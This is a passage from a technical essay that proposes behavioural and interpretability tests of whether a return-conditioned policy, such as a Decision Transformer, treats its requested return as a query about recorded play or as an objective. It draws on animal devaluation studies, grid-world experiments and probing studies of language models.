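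The steady gripper has a weight of $0.1\times1=0.1$ and the shaky one has a weight of $0.9\times0.375=0.34$. A query therefore uses the shaky gripper 77% of the time and ends with exactly two coins in 52% of episodes. A planner aiming for exactly two uses the steady gripper and always succeeds. Both average two coins, so a plot of average return against request would show a perfect match for each, and the experimenter has to look at how often each policy returns exactly two coins to tell them apart.

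Whether the test works also depends on the candidate objective. In the gripper example, if the objective were an *average* return of 2, the two grippers would be equally good, and the test could not tell a query from an objective.

The main confound is that a low request may simply select the behaviour of clumsy players, who happened to score about that much. The requested return may also be impossible to achieve. In an example from *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making*, a ball moves through a maze for 300 steps and earns $e^{-d}$ at each step, where $d$ is its distance from the goal. Requests of 10, 40 and 80 led to returns of 37.80, 46.85 and 80.16. The error was by far the largest for the lowest request, but to return 10 the ball would have to stay about 3.4 units from the goal. If the maze has no place that far away,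 no policy could have achieved that return.

The system in that illustration, called Doctor, contains a more explicit candidate for an objective than an ordinary Decision Transformer does. It generates several possible actions from requests near the one the user entered. A verifier then estimates the future reward after each action, and the program executes the action whose estimate is closest to the request. An unexpected reward lowers the remaining request, so the program tends to choose an action with a lower estimated future reward. Without this selection step, the average error rose from 12.0 to 28.6 for Walker and from 16.2 to 26.2 for HalfCheetah. Because the selection step compares consequences with the request, these results are no evidence that the part proposing the actions does so too.

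For ordinary Decision Transformers, the closest result so far comes from Tanaka and colleagues, whose Ant robot kept collecting reward at the same pace after reaching the requested total. They didn't give it a choice between a reliable and an unreliable way to reach the same low return, and nobody else appears to have done so.

### Test 4: require stitching

Stitching means joining parts of different recorded episodes into a course of action that no single episode contains. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, give an example with three actions, three steps and a state that never changes. Requests of 75, 80 and 81 are available from the recordings, but the sequence $a_2, a_3, a_3$ would return more. The rewards in this table are our own, chosen to give the same three totals:

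| Recorded actions | Rewards | Returns-to-go |
|---|---|---|
| $a_1, a_1, a_1$ | 45, 18, 12 | 75, 30, 12 |
| $a_2, a_2, a_2$ | 50, 16, 15 | 81, 31, 15 |
| $a_3, a_3, a_3$ | 40, 20, 20 | 80, 40, 20 |

Taking $a_2$ and then $a_3$ twice returns $50+20+20=90$. A planner that has learned the reward of each action at each step can work this out and will return 90 when that is the request. A query for 90 has no match, because no recorded step has that label. At a request of 81, the network takes $a_2$ and receives 50. The loop lowers the request to 31, which also corresponds to $a_2$, and the network ends with a total of 81.

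*Free from Bellman Completeness* (2023) points out that a return-conditioned policy that sees only the current state and the request can represent the optimal policy. It fails to stitch episodes together because its training gives it no reason to connect the first step of one episode with the last two steps of another.

Liu and colleagues solve the problem by ignoring the running total and requesting, at every step, the highest return-to-go recorded from the current state. In the table, the requests are 81, 40 and 20. These select $a_2$, $a_3$ and $a_3$, and the same network that returned 81 before now returns 90. The most important confound is therefore that a system can pass the stitching test because of the program that chooses its requests. To test the network itself, the experimenter has to enter 90 at the start and then change the request only by subtracting each reward.

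In larger environments, the method needs a second model to estimate the highest recorded return-to-go. Liu and colleagues tried it in a maze similar to Brandfonbrener and colleagues' easy maze. Some recordings went from the left to the goal, and others went upwards from the bottom without reaching it. A setting $\alpha$ controls how close the estimate comes to the highest recorded return. When 10% of the recordings reached the goal, the method stitched successfully with $\alpha=0.95$ but not with 0.85. When 1% did, it succeeded with 0.99 but not with 0.90. The proportion of successful recordings was the same within each pair, so success depended on the quality of the requests.

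Results on standard benchmarks are mixed. Over nine robot datasets, a plain network scored 602 in total with the new requests and between 491 and 524 with each of three fixed requests. With a Decision Transformer, the total rose only from 673 to 688. These tasks reward good movement in general, so a better score doesn't establish that the robot joined parts of different episodes. In two medium-sized mazes for a four-legged robot, neither the plain network nor the improved version scored above 0.5 out of 100.

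Another confound is that a network's default behaviour may happen to lead to the goal. In the easy maze, the network reached the goal by a route that no single episode contained, but it did so by going the way most episodes went. In a fair stitching test, most episodes go the wrong way at the start, as they do in the hard maze.

### Test 5: block the usual route and leave a new one

Suppose a robot always reached a reward of 4 through a door. After training, the experimenter locks the door but leaves open a side corridor to the same reward. The recorded players used the corridor only on their way to smaller rewards.

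When the requested return is 4, the objective reading predicts that the robot will take the corridor. On the query reading, its choice depends on the recorded episodes, in which every return of 4 came through the door. The robot will keep going to the door if the lock makes little difference to the network's calculation. Otherwise, Bayes' rule gives no prediction, because no recorded episode combines a locked door with a return of 4.

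The robot could fail for reasons unrelated to whether the input is its objective. It may be unable to see the lock, or a locked door may be so unfamiliar that the network's output is close to random. The robot may also lack information about where the corridor leads. The recordings should therefore include locked doors and full journeys through the corridor, but never together with a return of 4. A planner that succeeds after learning from the same recordings would confirm that they contain enough information.

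A robot could also succeed because its network learned a simple rule, to turn aside at locked doors, if many training episodes showed robots doing so. A test with two side corridors, only one of which leads to the reward, helps check for this, since a robot following that rule would take the wrong corridor about as often as the right one.

This test is a proposal. Nobody appears to have run it on a return-conditioned policy.

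### Test 6: change what an outcome is worth

Psychologists developed this test on rats, and *Predictive representations* (2024) counts work by Adams and Dickinson in 1981 and by Dickinson in 1985 among its key findings. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, describes the usual procedure:

1. A rat learns to press a lever for food pellets.
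2. Away from the lever, the experimenter gives the rat pellets together with an injection that makes it sick. A control group receives the pellets and the injection on separate days.
3. Both groups get the lever back, but pressing it no longer produces pellets.

A rat that presses in order to get pellets now presses less than the controls, while one that presses out of habit presses as much as they do, even though it would refuse a pellet. The last phase must include no pellets, because the rat could learn from them that pressing is no longer worthwhile, and even a habit would fade.

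The procedure needs two checks. The first is that the outcome has really lost its value. In *Reward-Related Behavioral Paradigms for Addiction Research in the Mouse*, mice ate far fewer pellets after the injections but pressed as often as the controls, so a failure to devalue the food can't explain their pressing. The second check is for general sluggishness, since a sick or full animal may do less of everything. Researchers therefore often give a rat two levers with different foods and devalue only one food. *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure* used this design, and all three groups of rats pressed the lever for the devalued food less than the other one. *Chronic alcohol drinking persistently suppresses thalamostriatal excitation of cholinergic neurons* turns the comparison into an index:

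$$\frac{\text{presses}_{\text{valued}}-\text{presses}_{\text{devalued}}}{\text{presses}_{\text{valued}}+\text{presses}_{\text{devalued}}}$$

With 60 presses for the valued food and 20 for the other, the index is 0.5. A pure habit scores about 0.

Even in rats, the result depends on how the animal was trained. Bouton reports that about 360 rewarded presses can produce a habit when the lever is always available. In another experiment, rats could earn food only during a tone, and they earned it in only half of the tones. These rats still pressed for the sake of the food after about 1,054 rewarded presses. When every tone brought food, a habit developed. Bouton also finds that unexpected rewards or a change of surroundings can restore goal-directed pressing, so a habitual response doesn't prove that the rat has forgotten what the lever does.

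The equivalent test for a return-conditioned policy is to change the reward at one exit and keep the request the same. The test is unfair if the experimenter does this without signalling the change to the network, because a network with fixed weights cannot detect it before acting, whether or not it contains a planner. The rat could learn about the change by tasting the pellets.

A fair test has to give the network the following:

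- An input that reveals the change, such as a sign on each exit showing what it pays.
- Training in which the numbers on the signs varied and always matched the payments, so that the network could learn what they mean.
- A test combination of signs that never occurred in training, although each sign had shown each number before.
- A choice that comes before any reward, so that the loop can't correct the behaviour by changing the request.

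Retraining the network on recordings with the new rewards would also expose it to the change, but both readings predict that retraining will alter the behaviour. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) proposes a devaluation test for studying compulsive behaviour in AI agents. The experimenter either tells the agent that an outcome is now worthless or sets its reward to zero in a separate training phase, and then tests the agent without feedback. A separate test checks whether the agent knows which response earns which outcome. That check would be useful here too, because a network that has never learned where the exits lead can't redirect itself.

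Computer scientists use a test similar to devaluation. Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, trained agents in a grid of 25 by 4 cells with an exit at each end. One exit gave a reward of 4 and the other a reward of 2. They then lowered the larger reward to 1 and let each agent experience the change only near that exit, behind a one-way passage. They then started the agents in the middle and measured how much more training they needed before they reliably went to the other exit. An agent that had learned a model of the grid and planned with it needed no further training, even when it had learned the model slowly. Two agents that learned without a model lost the equivalent of about 15,000 and 40,000 training steps.

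All of those agents could update themselves during the experiment. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023), which uses a simplified version, stresses that the agent gets no explicit signal of the change and has to learn it from experience. A return-conditioned policy could take part only if someone trained it further on recordings from near the first exit. Those recordings would carry the new label 1, while the old recordings from the middle of the grid would still link a move towards that exit with 4. The informative test would then be to request 1 from the middle. A planner there would head for the first exit, but no recorded episode from the middle has the label 1.

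*Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022) argues that a perfect score on such a test shows that a method adapts to local changes but gives little further evidence about whether it learned a model. No one is known to have run the proposed devaluation test with visible signs on return-conditioned policies.

### Test 7: combine two requests

A system with an objective should be able to pursue it together with a second one, even if no example shows how. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (2024) contains a task that could test this. A robot has to collect two keys and return to the start, and each key earns a reward of 1. The recordings come from two manually controlled policies, each of which fetches only one of the keys.

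With a single return input, requesting a return of 2 makes this a test of stitching. It becomes a test of combination if each key has its own input, so that a user can request the red key, the blue key or both. A planner that receives both requests fetches both keys. A network that treats the requests as a query has no examples of fetching both keys to draw on. It might fetch one key and stop, or mix the two recorded routes and reach neither key, as in Abel and Ho's example of a rat that takes the average of two paths.

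The network has never received two requests at once, so it might fail only because the format is new. To remove this confound, the experimenter can add a third key, include recordings of players who fetched red and green or green and blue, and test only the pair left out, red and blue. If the network can't repeat the recorded pairs, its failure on the new one means little.

Success also needs checking, because a network might have learned only a rule about keys, such as "two requests mean fetch one key, then the other". A stronger test combines requests that interfere with each other, such as a return of 2 and a limit on the number of steps, where going for the nearest key first makes the limit impossible to meet.

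This version is also a proposal that nobody appears to have run to separate the two readings.

### A complete design in a grid of nine cells

Several of these tests fit into one small world. The grid has the shape of a plus sign, with a start cell in the middle and four arms of two cells each. One-way gates close behind the robot, so only the first move is a choice:

- **North:** firm ground, and an exit that always pays 2.
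- **West:** ice. Half the time the robot slides to an exit that pays 2, and otherwise it falls into a hole and gets 0.
- **East:** firm ground, and an exit that always pays 4.
- **South:** a resting place that always pays 0.

The experimenter makes three datasets of 100,000 episodes each. In every dataset, 10% of the recorded players go east and 10% go south. The other 80% go north or west, and the share of all players who take the ice is 8%, 40% or 72%, depending on the dataset. Every action therefore has at least 8,000 examples, enough to estimate the chance of sliding to the exit to within about one percentage point.

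Three systems learn from each dataset. The first is the return-conditioned network. The second is the same network without the return input, which can only copy the players. The third is a planner like the one van Seijen and colleagues used. It estimates the results of each move from the same recordings and picks the move most likely to return exactly the requested amount. The planner isn't given the rules of the grid, because a fair comparison requires it to start with the same knowledge as the network.

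Bayes' rule predicts how often the network takes the ice if it answers a query:

| Players who take the ice | Request of 0 | Request of 2 | Request of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 29% | 5% | 0% |
| 40% | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| 72% | 78% | 82% | 0% |

The planner never takes the ice. In all three datasets, it goes south when the user requests 0, north for 2 and east for 4. The network without a return input takes the ice as often as the players did, whatever the user requests.

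Requesting a return of 4 tests whether the network can do the task. Only the east exit pays 4, so the network should always go there under both readings. If it doesn't, it has failed to learn the task, and its other results don't count. Training each network several times would show how much the results vary by chance. The experimenter could also shuffle the returns before training, as Wang did, to check that the response depends on what the numbers mean.

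Requesting a return of 2 combines tests 1 and 2. If the request works as a query, the odds of ice against firm ground are 1 to 18, 1 to 2 and 4.5 to 1, which gives $k=1$. The network without a return input also has $k=1$, so the slope alone doesn't show whether the return-conditioned network responds to the request. But a network that ignored the request would still go east 10% of the time, while one that treated it as a query would never go east.

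Requesting 0 is a version of test 3. The robot is sure to get 0 if it rests, but if it crosses the ice it gets 0 only by falling through. A robot that crosses in 78% of episodes when asked for 0 isn't trying to get 0 as reliably as it can.

An easier standard would miss these differences. *Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization* (2026) calls a policy consistent if it achieves a goal better when aiming for that goal than when aiming for another. On the iciest dataset, a query returns exactly 2 in 59% of episodes when the user requests 2 and in 39% when the user requests 0. It returns 0 in 61% of episodes when the user requests 0 and in 41% when the user requests 2. The policy is therefore consistent, although the planner achieves the requested result every time.

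In test 6, the experimenter adds signs to the north and east exits and records new data in which the players ignore the signs. The recordings cover three combinations: north 2 with east 4, both 2, and both 4. The test uses the missing combination, north 4 with east 2, and requests 2. The planner now goes east.

A network that goes north has kept to the old route, but going east has two possible explanations. The network may have found a new way to reach the same result, or it may have learned to look for a sign that matches the request while still weighing each route by how many players took it. In the second case, it would take the ice in 29%, 67% and 78% of episodes across the three datasets. The experimenter should therefore repeat the sign test on all three, because this network would look much like the planner on a single dataset with little ice.

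Nobody appears to have run this experiment. If the network followed the table, that would be strong evidence against the candidate objective, because the planner shows that the recordings contain enough information to do better. If the network matched the planner, the conclusion would depend on how it was trained. For example, ESPER's averages would label the ice 1, firm ground north 2 and the resting place 0, so a network trained on those labels would match the planner at all three requests in the grid without signs.

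### The seven tests compared

In the objective column, the candidate objective is to return exactly the requested amount as often as possible. In test 7, the system must also satisfy the second request.

| Test | Query reading predicts | Objective reading predicts | Main confound | Results for return-conditioned policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Change how common an action is | Odds change in proportion | No change | Too few examples of rare actions | Partial: Brandfonbrener and colleagues' network followed the most common direction |
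| 2. Sure and lucky route | Mixture that depends on the players | Sure route | Always executing the most probable action | Run: Paster and colleagues' networks often gambled |
| 3. Low return | Copies players who happened to score low | Uses the most reliable way to score low | Clumsiness, or a return that is impossible | Partial: Tanaka and colleagues' Ant kept collecting reward; no known run with a sure and a sloppy way |
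| 4. Stitching | No answer for an unrecorded total | Joins the parts | A program that picks new requests, or a lucky default | Run: plain conditioning failed in the hard maze; Liu and colleagues succeeded in theirs by changing the requests |
| 5. Blocked route | Old route, or no clear prediction | New route | The network can't see the block or doesn't know the detour | Proposal, no known run |
| 6. Changed worth of an outcome | Old choice, or no clear prediction | New choice | The change never reaches the network's inputs | Proposal, no known run |
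| 7. Two requests | No answer without a recorded example | Satisfies both | The network has never received two requests together | Proposal, no known run |

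## What behaviour leaves undecided and what internal evidence adds

A network could pass all seven tests while only answering queries, or fail them while aiming for the requested return. The results depend on how skilled the recorded players were and how much the network has learned about its environment, and observing its actions is not enough to determine either.

### How each reading can look like the other

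Suppose every recorded player in the nine-cell grid was a good planner who first picked a target return and then took the surest way to it. Nobody who wanted 2 stepped onto the ice, so in the recordings a return of 2 always follows a move north. A network that answers queries will then always go north when the user requests 2. If the players also read signs and walked around locked doors, the network will do that too. In each case, the network copies moves that the players chose for their consequences.

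A few reckless players in the training data barely change the network's behaviour. If 95 of 100 recorded players in the gambling task took the safe action and 5 gambled, a perfectly trained network with a target of 1 gambles 2.6% of the time, which could easily be mistaken for a planner's occasional error. The experimenter can instead test situations that the players never faced. But Bayes' rule gives no prediction for those situations, so success there is evidence against the query reading only if we also assume something about how such a network generalises.

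A planner with false beliefs can look like a query. Suppose it has wrongly learned that the ice always holds, so the ice and the firm ground seem equally good when the user requests 2. If the planner breaks ties by following the players' habits, its odds of taking the ice are proportional to theirs, as they would be for a query. Training a separate planner on the same recordings can show that the recordings contained the truth about the ice, but not that the network learned it.

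The number of trials also limits what an experimenter can conclude. A network that crosses the ice in 5% of runs has a 60% chance of avoiding it in all of the first ten, and an experimenter would need about 60 runs without a crossing to make a 5% rate implausible. More runs of the same test don't show how the network behaves in other situations. If a maze has 30 forks and the experimenter has tested 20, there are 1,024 ways to behave at the other ten, and each is consistent with some goal.

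All these problems arise in an experiment reported in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B moved through text grids, prompted to reach a goal square in as few steps as possible. The conditioning input was therefore an instruction in words, not a target return. Some grids contained a key but no door, so the key was useless. The model reached the goal in 98.9% of these runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. Another grid had two equally short paths, one with a useless key on it, and the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs.

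Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games. The query reading predicts this sort of behaviour, because players in written accounts of games collect keys. But a model could behave the same way if it aimed only for the goal square and misjudged when keys are useful, or if it aimed for both the goal square and any key near its path.

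Experiments can identify an agent's goal in principle. Amin and Singh showed this for an agent that sees everything, acts optimally and generalises perfectly, provided the experimenter can design its environments. Arghal and colleagues, who cite the result, think a language model is unlikely to meet these conditions. Return-conditioned policies often don't meet them either, because they don't act optimally.

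### Whether goal-directedness can be measured

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because any measure describes how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system.

They have three main objections to measuring it from behaviour:

- **Ability:** In a maze without cheese, every path is equally good for getting cheese, so a mouse that wanders at random is as optimal as any other. The measure of MacDermott and colleagues assigns a score of zero when a system can't affect the outcome. But Rajcic and Søgaard reply that what counts as affecting it depends on how the researcher sets up the model.
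- **Detail:** A mouse that eats a piece of cheese might be after that piece, any cheese or an end to its hunger. Researchers can always add another condition to a goal, and the mouse's behaviour so far may fit both versions.
- **Other agents:** If two mice race for the cheese and each chooses in response to the other, the researcher has to model what each mouse expects the other to do. The calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

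They raise different objections to looking inside the system. Two systems can pursue the same goal through entirely different mechanisms, so a method that recognises one may miss the other. A goal may also lie partly outside the system. For example, a mouse that has learned to search for something yellow may reliably find cheese without representing cheese.

Rajcic and Søgaard support the first point with an experiment. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and trained a classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, although they concede that the classifier's limits might explain the result.

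The objections are weaker when the question is only whether a target return works as a query or as an objective. An experimenter can choose a task in which the actions matter and check that the network can do it, as with the request for 4 in the nine-cell grid. The grid contains only one robot, so the problem of mutual prediction doesn't arise. The problem of detail remains, because "return 2" and "reach an exit whose sign shows 2" may predict the same moves. But the experimenter can separate any two named candidates by finding a situation where they predict different moves, even though no experiment can rule out every candidate at once.

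The experiment with raw weights also tests whether separately trained networks encode goals in the same way, which we don't need to know to study a target return. We can instead compare how one network behaves internally when it is given two different target returns.

The point about goals outside the system does apply here. The network may never represent the reward function that gives the target return its meaning. If a network has learned to score 50, a search of its internals might find a representation of 50 but none of coins.

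Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and apply them in suitable settings. A verdict about a target return therefore holds only for the objective and environment that the experimenter specified. That is enough for a developer who wants to know whether the network will apply what it has learned to a new request.

### What each reading predicts inside the network

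A represented objective is an internal state that stands for a result and guides action together with the network's information about the world. If a network represents a target return as an objective, we would expect to find a signal for the requested return, a prediction of what each action leads to, and a comparison of the two. The predictions should not depend on the request, because requesting a return of 2 does not make the ice any safer.

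A network can respond to requests without any of these predictions. In the simplest case, it gives each action the score

$$z_a = b_a(s) + w_a(s)\,R$$

and favours actions with higher scores. Here $b_a(s)$ is a preference that depends only on the state, and $w_a(s)$ sets how strongly the request $R$ pushes for or against the action. A higher request might push the robot forward at an empty square and have no effect at a wall. The signal shifts the preferences directly, and the network never calculates what moving forward would lead to. This favours the query reading, because the pushes reflect which actions went with which returns in the recordings.

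Finding that a network compares the conditioning input with the predicted consequences of its actions is better evidence that the input is an objective, but a network that uses the input as a query about recorded play could make the same comparison. It could use Bayes' rule, predicting how likely each action is to produce return $R$ and then weighting the result by how often the recorded players took that action. The prediction looks like planning, and only the weighting distinguishes the query from an objective. An experimenter who finds a comparison therefore still has to check whether an action's popularity among the recorded players also affects the choice.

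We would learn little from finding an internal counter that tracks the remaining return, because the loop already supplies one. Rajcic and Søgaard mention that El-Gaby and colleagues found brain activity in mice that tracks progress through a task. They take this finding to show that an animal can reach a goal without representing it explicitly.

### The return signal in a one-layer Decision Transformer

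The grid-game network that Bloom and Paul Colognese studied is small enough to analyse part by part. It has a single layer with two attention heads, the components that move information between inputs, and its only inputs are the current view and the requested return. Bloom left out some standard operations so he could split each action's score into contributions from the network's parts.

The request enters the network as a single number multiplied by a learned vector. This vector points strongly towards "forward rather than right". If the rest of the network passed the product on unchanged, raising the request by 1 would add about 1.13 to the score for moving forward relative to turning right, which roughly triples the odds. It would hardly affect the choice between right and left.

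The view has its own influence, whatever the request. Bloom estimated how much the square directly in front of the robot adds to the preference for forward over right:

| Square in front | Contribution to "forward over right" |
|---|---|
| Empty | 0.27 |
| Wall | −3.17 |
| Obstacle | 0.14 |
| Goal | 1.42 |

The attention heads then adjust these preferences. When something is in front of the robot, one head draws less on the request and more on the view, which removes some of the push to move forward. For obstacles, the head also pushes against moving forward. Bloom identified the heads' roles by replacing their outputs with averages. When the first head's output was replaced, the robot walked into obstacles at a request of 0.9. Replacing the other head's output made the robot enter the goal square from above at a request of −1.

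These replacements show that the heads cause the behaviour, not just that they carry information about it. The mechanism Bloom found resembles the formula with direct pushes, with different weights for different views. He found no part that predicts a return and compares it with the request. But this was a proof of concept, and he adjusted the training to make the network easy to interpret.

The network's achieved returns are consistent with this account. They matched requests of −1, 0 and about 1, but followed an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. When asked for a return of about 0.3, the network achieved a return closer to 0.8. Rewards in the recordings shrank with time, so a return of 0.3 meant reaching the goal late. In a comment, Bloom attributes the mismatch to the training data, which contained far more episodes with returns near 0.8 than near 0.3.

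Bloom first suggested that the moving obstacles made exact timing hard. A commenter replied that the delays should be able to average out, so a robot aiming for 14 steps might take between 10 and 18. Bloom agreed that this might happen with unlimited data. But with so few examples of low positive returns, arriving at the wrong time adds little to the training loss compared with failing altogether.

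A network that treated the request as a query and answered it perfectly would copy the slow episodes and return 0.3, so missing 0.3 is a failure of learning on either reading. But the miss fits poorly with the objective reading, because the network has the skills it needs and doesn't combine them. At a request of 0, it avoids walls, obstacles and the goal until the episode ends, and at a high request it walks to the goal. To return 0.3, it would only have to avoid all three for a while and then walk to the goal.

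### A transformer trained to imitate an agent

Bloom's follow-up, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator*, trained the three-layer Decision Transformer for the memory task on recordings of a skilled agent. In this task, a ball or a key indicates where to go, and the agent earns a reward for turning to the matching object at the end of a corridor. Bloom recorded 24,000 episodes and made the agent's actions much more random in two thirds of them so that the data included failures.

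At a request of 0.9, the transformer goes to the matching object, and at 0 it goes to the other one, which might suggest that it can aim for success or failure. But at 0 it also gives some probability to useless actions, such as dropping an object it doesn't have, which it never does at 0.9. Bloom says the request leaks information about which version of the agent the transformer is simulating. A low return suggests the random version, which takes pointless actions. The useless actions therefore support the query reading, but not conclusively, because running out of time also gives a return of 0, so a planner aiming for 0 could waste moves and still reach its target.

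In one arrangement of the objects, when the request is 0.9, the transformer is uncertain at the end of the corridor, turns around to look at the first object again and then goes to the right place. This looks like a planner gathering information. But when the request is 0, it turns towards the wrong object from the same position 88% of the time. It must therefore already have information about which object is wrong, which also identifies the right one because there are only two. A planner could use that information for both requests and would save time by not looking back. If the recorded agent often looked back in this arrangement, a query would reproduce the habit.

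*Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT*, a second study of this transformer, found an internal direction that indicates whether the first object is a key or a ball. Adding two decoy objects to the first view usually shifted the left–right preference 80 to 90% as much as swapping the object did. Editing the direction itself often reversed the preference too. The transformer therefore uses this information, at both high and low requests.

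This is some evidence for knowledge that different requests share. But the shared knowledge is a fact about what the robot saw, not a prediction of what an action would earn. A lookup table could also use the first object to choose a row and the request to choose a column. The study leaves open how the transformer uses the request. It mentions unpublished results that the transformer detects separate ranges of requested return, which seems closer to choosing a column than to measuring the distance from a target. Bloom had earlier tried to trace the request by copying internal activations between runs with requested returns of 0 and 0.9, but the results were so strange that he wondered whether he had made a mistake.

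### Maps and plans in GPT-OSS-20B

Arghal and colleagues searched a much larger network for the information a planner would need. They trained probes, small networks that predict a particular fact from a larger network's internal activations. One probe predicted a square's contents from the activations and the square's coordinates.

The best probe identified about 70% of squares correctly, and up to 75.7% in 11 by 11 grids. It found between 83% and 99% of goal squares, but it also labelled neighbouring squares as the goal. The square it rated most likely to be the goal was on average less than two steps from the actual goal, even in the largest grids. It often missed walls. After the model wrote out its reasoning, accuracy fell from 75% to 60%.

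Another probe was used to predict the model's next ten moves at once. It predicted the first move correctly 66% of the time using activations from after the reasoning, compared with 25% for guessing. Using activations from before the reasoning, it predicted all of the first five moves correctly 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. A larger probe did no better overall, which suggests the probe wasn't solving the maze on its own.

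The decoded maps can distinguish an inaccurate representation of the world from a missing goal. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were right on the map the probe decoded. Arghal and colleagues conclude that inaccurate maps, rather than a lack of goal-directedness, can explain many of the model's errors.

That conclusion needs some caution because two of the four moves in an open grid are often equally good, so a move that is wrong on the real map has a fair chance of being right on a slightly different one. The decoded maps also predicted the model's moves less well overall than the real grids did, with 82.5% of moves optimal on the decoded map and about 87% on the real one. The decoded maps did better than the real grids when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the robot and the goal, but this also makes it easier for any move to count as optimal.

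### From reading information to changing it

*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) notes that a probe can find information in a network without showing what role it plays in the network's output. The target return, for example, is an input, so a probe could probably read it from the early layers of a network that ignores it. A probe might also find a predicted return only because the view contains enough information to calculate it.

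To find out whether a network uses some information, researchers have to change that information inside the network and see whether the behaviour changes as predicted. Arghal and colleagues tried this by moving the robot or the goal in a copy of the grid and transferring activations from one run to the other. Changing a single layer never altered the chosen move in 456 attempts. Changing every layer at once did, but this replaces so much of the calculation that it can't show whether the decoded map matters. They leave open whether the maps have a causal role.

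Networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares, provide better evidence. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used levels with a short and a long path, where the network planned to take the short one by default. When the researchers edited its representation of where it would move, both the decoded plan and the later moves switched to the long path. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) measures the share of such edits that change the network's action accordingly. These results show that a network follows an internal plan, but not that it chose the plan by comparing its consequences with a goal.

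Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, edited something closer to a goal, an internal state that led to the same result by different means. They found 122 attention heads in a programming model, Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B, that carry what the next piece of code should do, such as checking for palindromes. When they copied the heads' output from a Python program into a C++ program, the model wrote different code that performed at least part of the same operation in up to 96% of cases.

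They propose that the model repeatedly rereads the task, compares it with the code written so far and writes what is missing. This process compares the task with progress, not with the predicted consequences of alternative actions. They also report that models of this size don't reliably overcome unexpected obstacles, which is where comparing consequences would matter most.

For a return-conditioned policy, the informative edit would change a predicted consequence and leave the request alone. Suppose that probes find a signal in the nine-cell grid for how likely firm ground is to lead to a return of 2. The experimenter lowers it from 100% to 40%, so that the ice, at 50%, is now the better way to return 2. If the network compares consequences with the request but also weights actions by their popularity, Bayes' rule gives the middle columns of this table, which is our own arithmetic. A planner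 switches completely:

| Players who take the ice | Query before the edit | Query after the edit | Planner before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 5% | 12% | 0%, then 100% |
| 40% | 33% | 56% | 0%, then 100% |
| 72% | 82% | 92% | 0%, then 100% |

A network whose request only makes actions more or less likely has no predicted return, so editing whatever the probe found should not change its choice. A control helps rule out the possibility that editing disrupts the network in general. With a request of 2, changing the predicted return of the east exit from 4 to 5 should not change the choice on any of these accounts.

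An edit with no effect would still be hard to interpret, because a network can store the same information in several places. When Sen Sharma and colleagues cut off their 122 heads from the task description, the programming model did almost as well as before. Its performance dropped sharply only when they cut off 250 heads.
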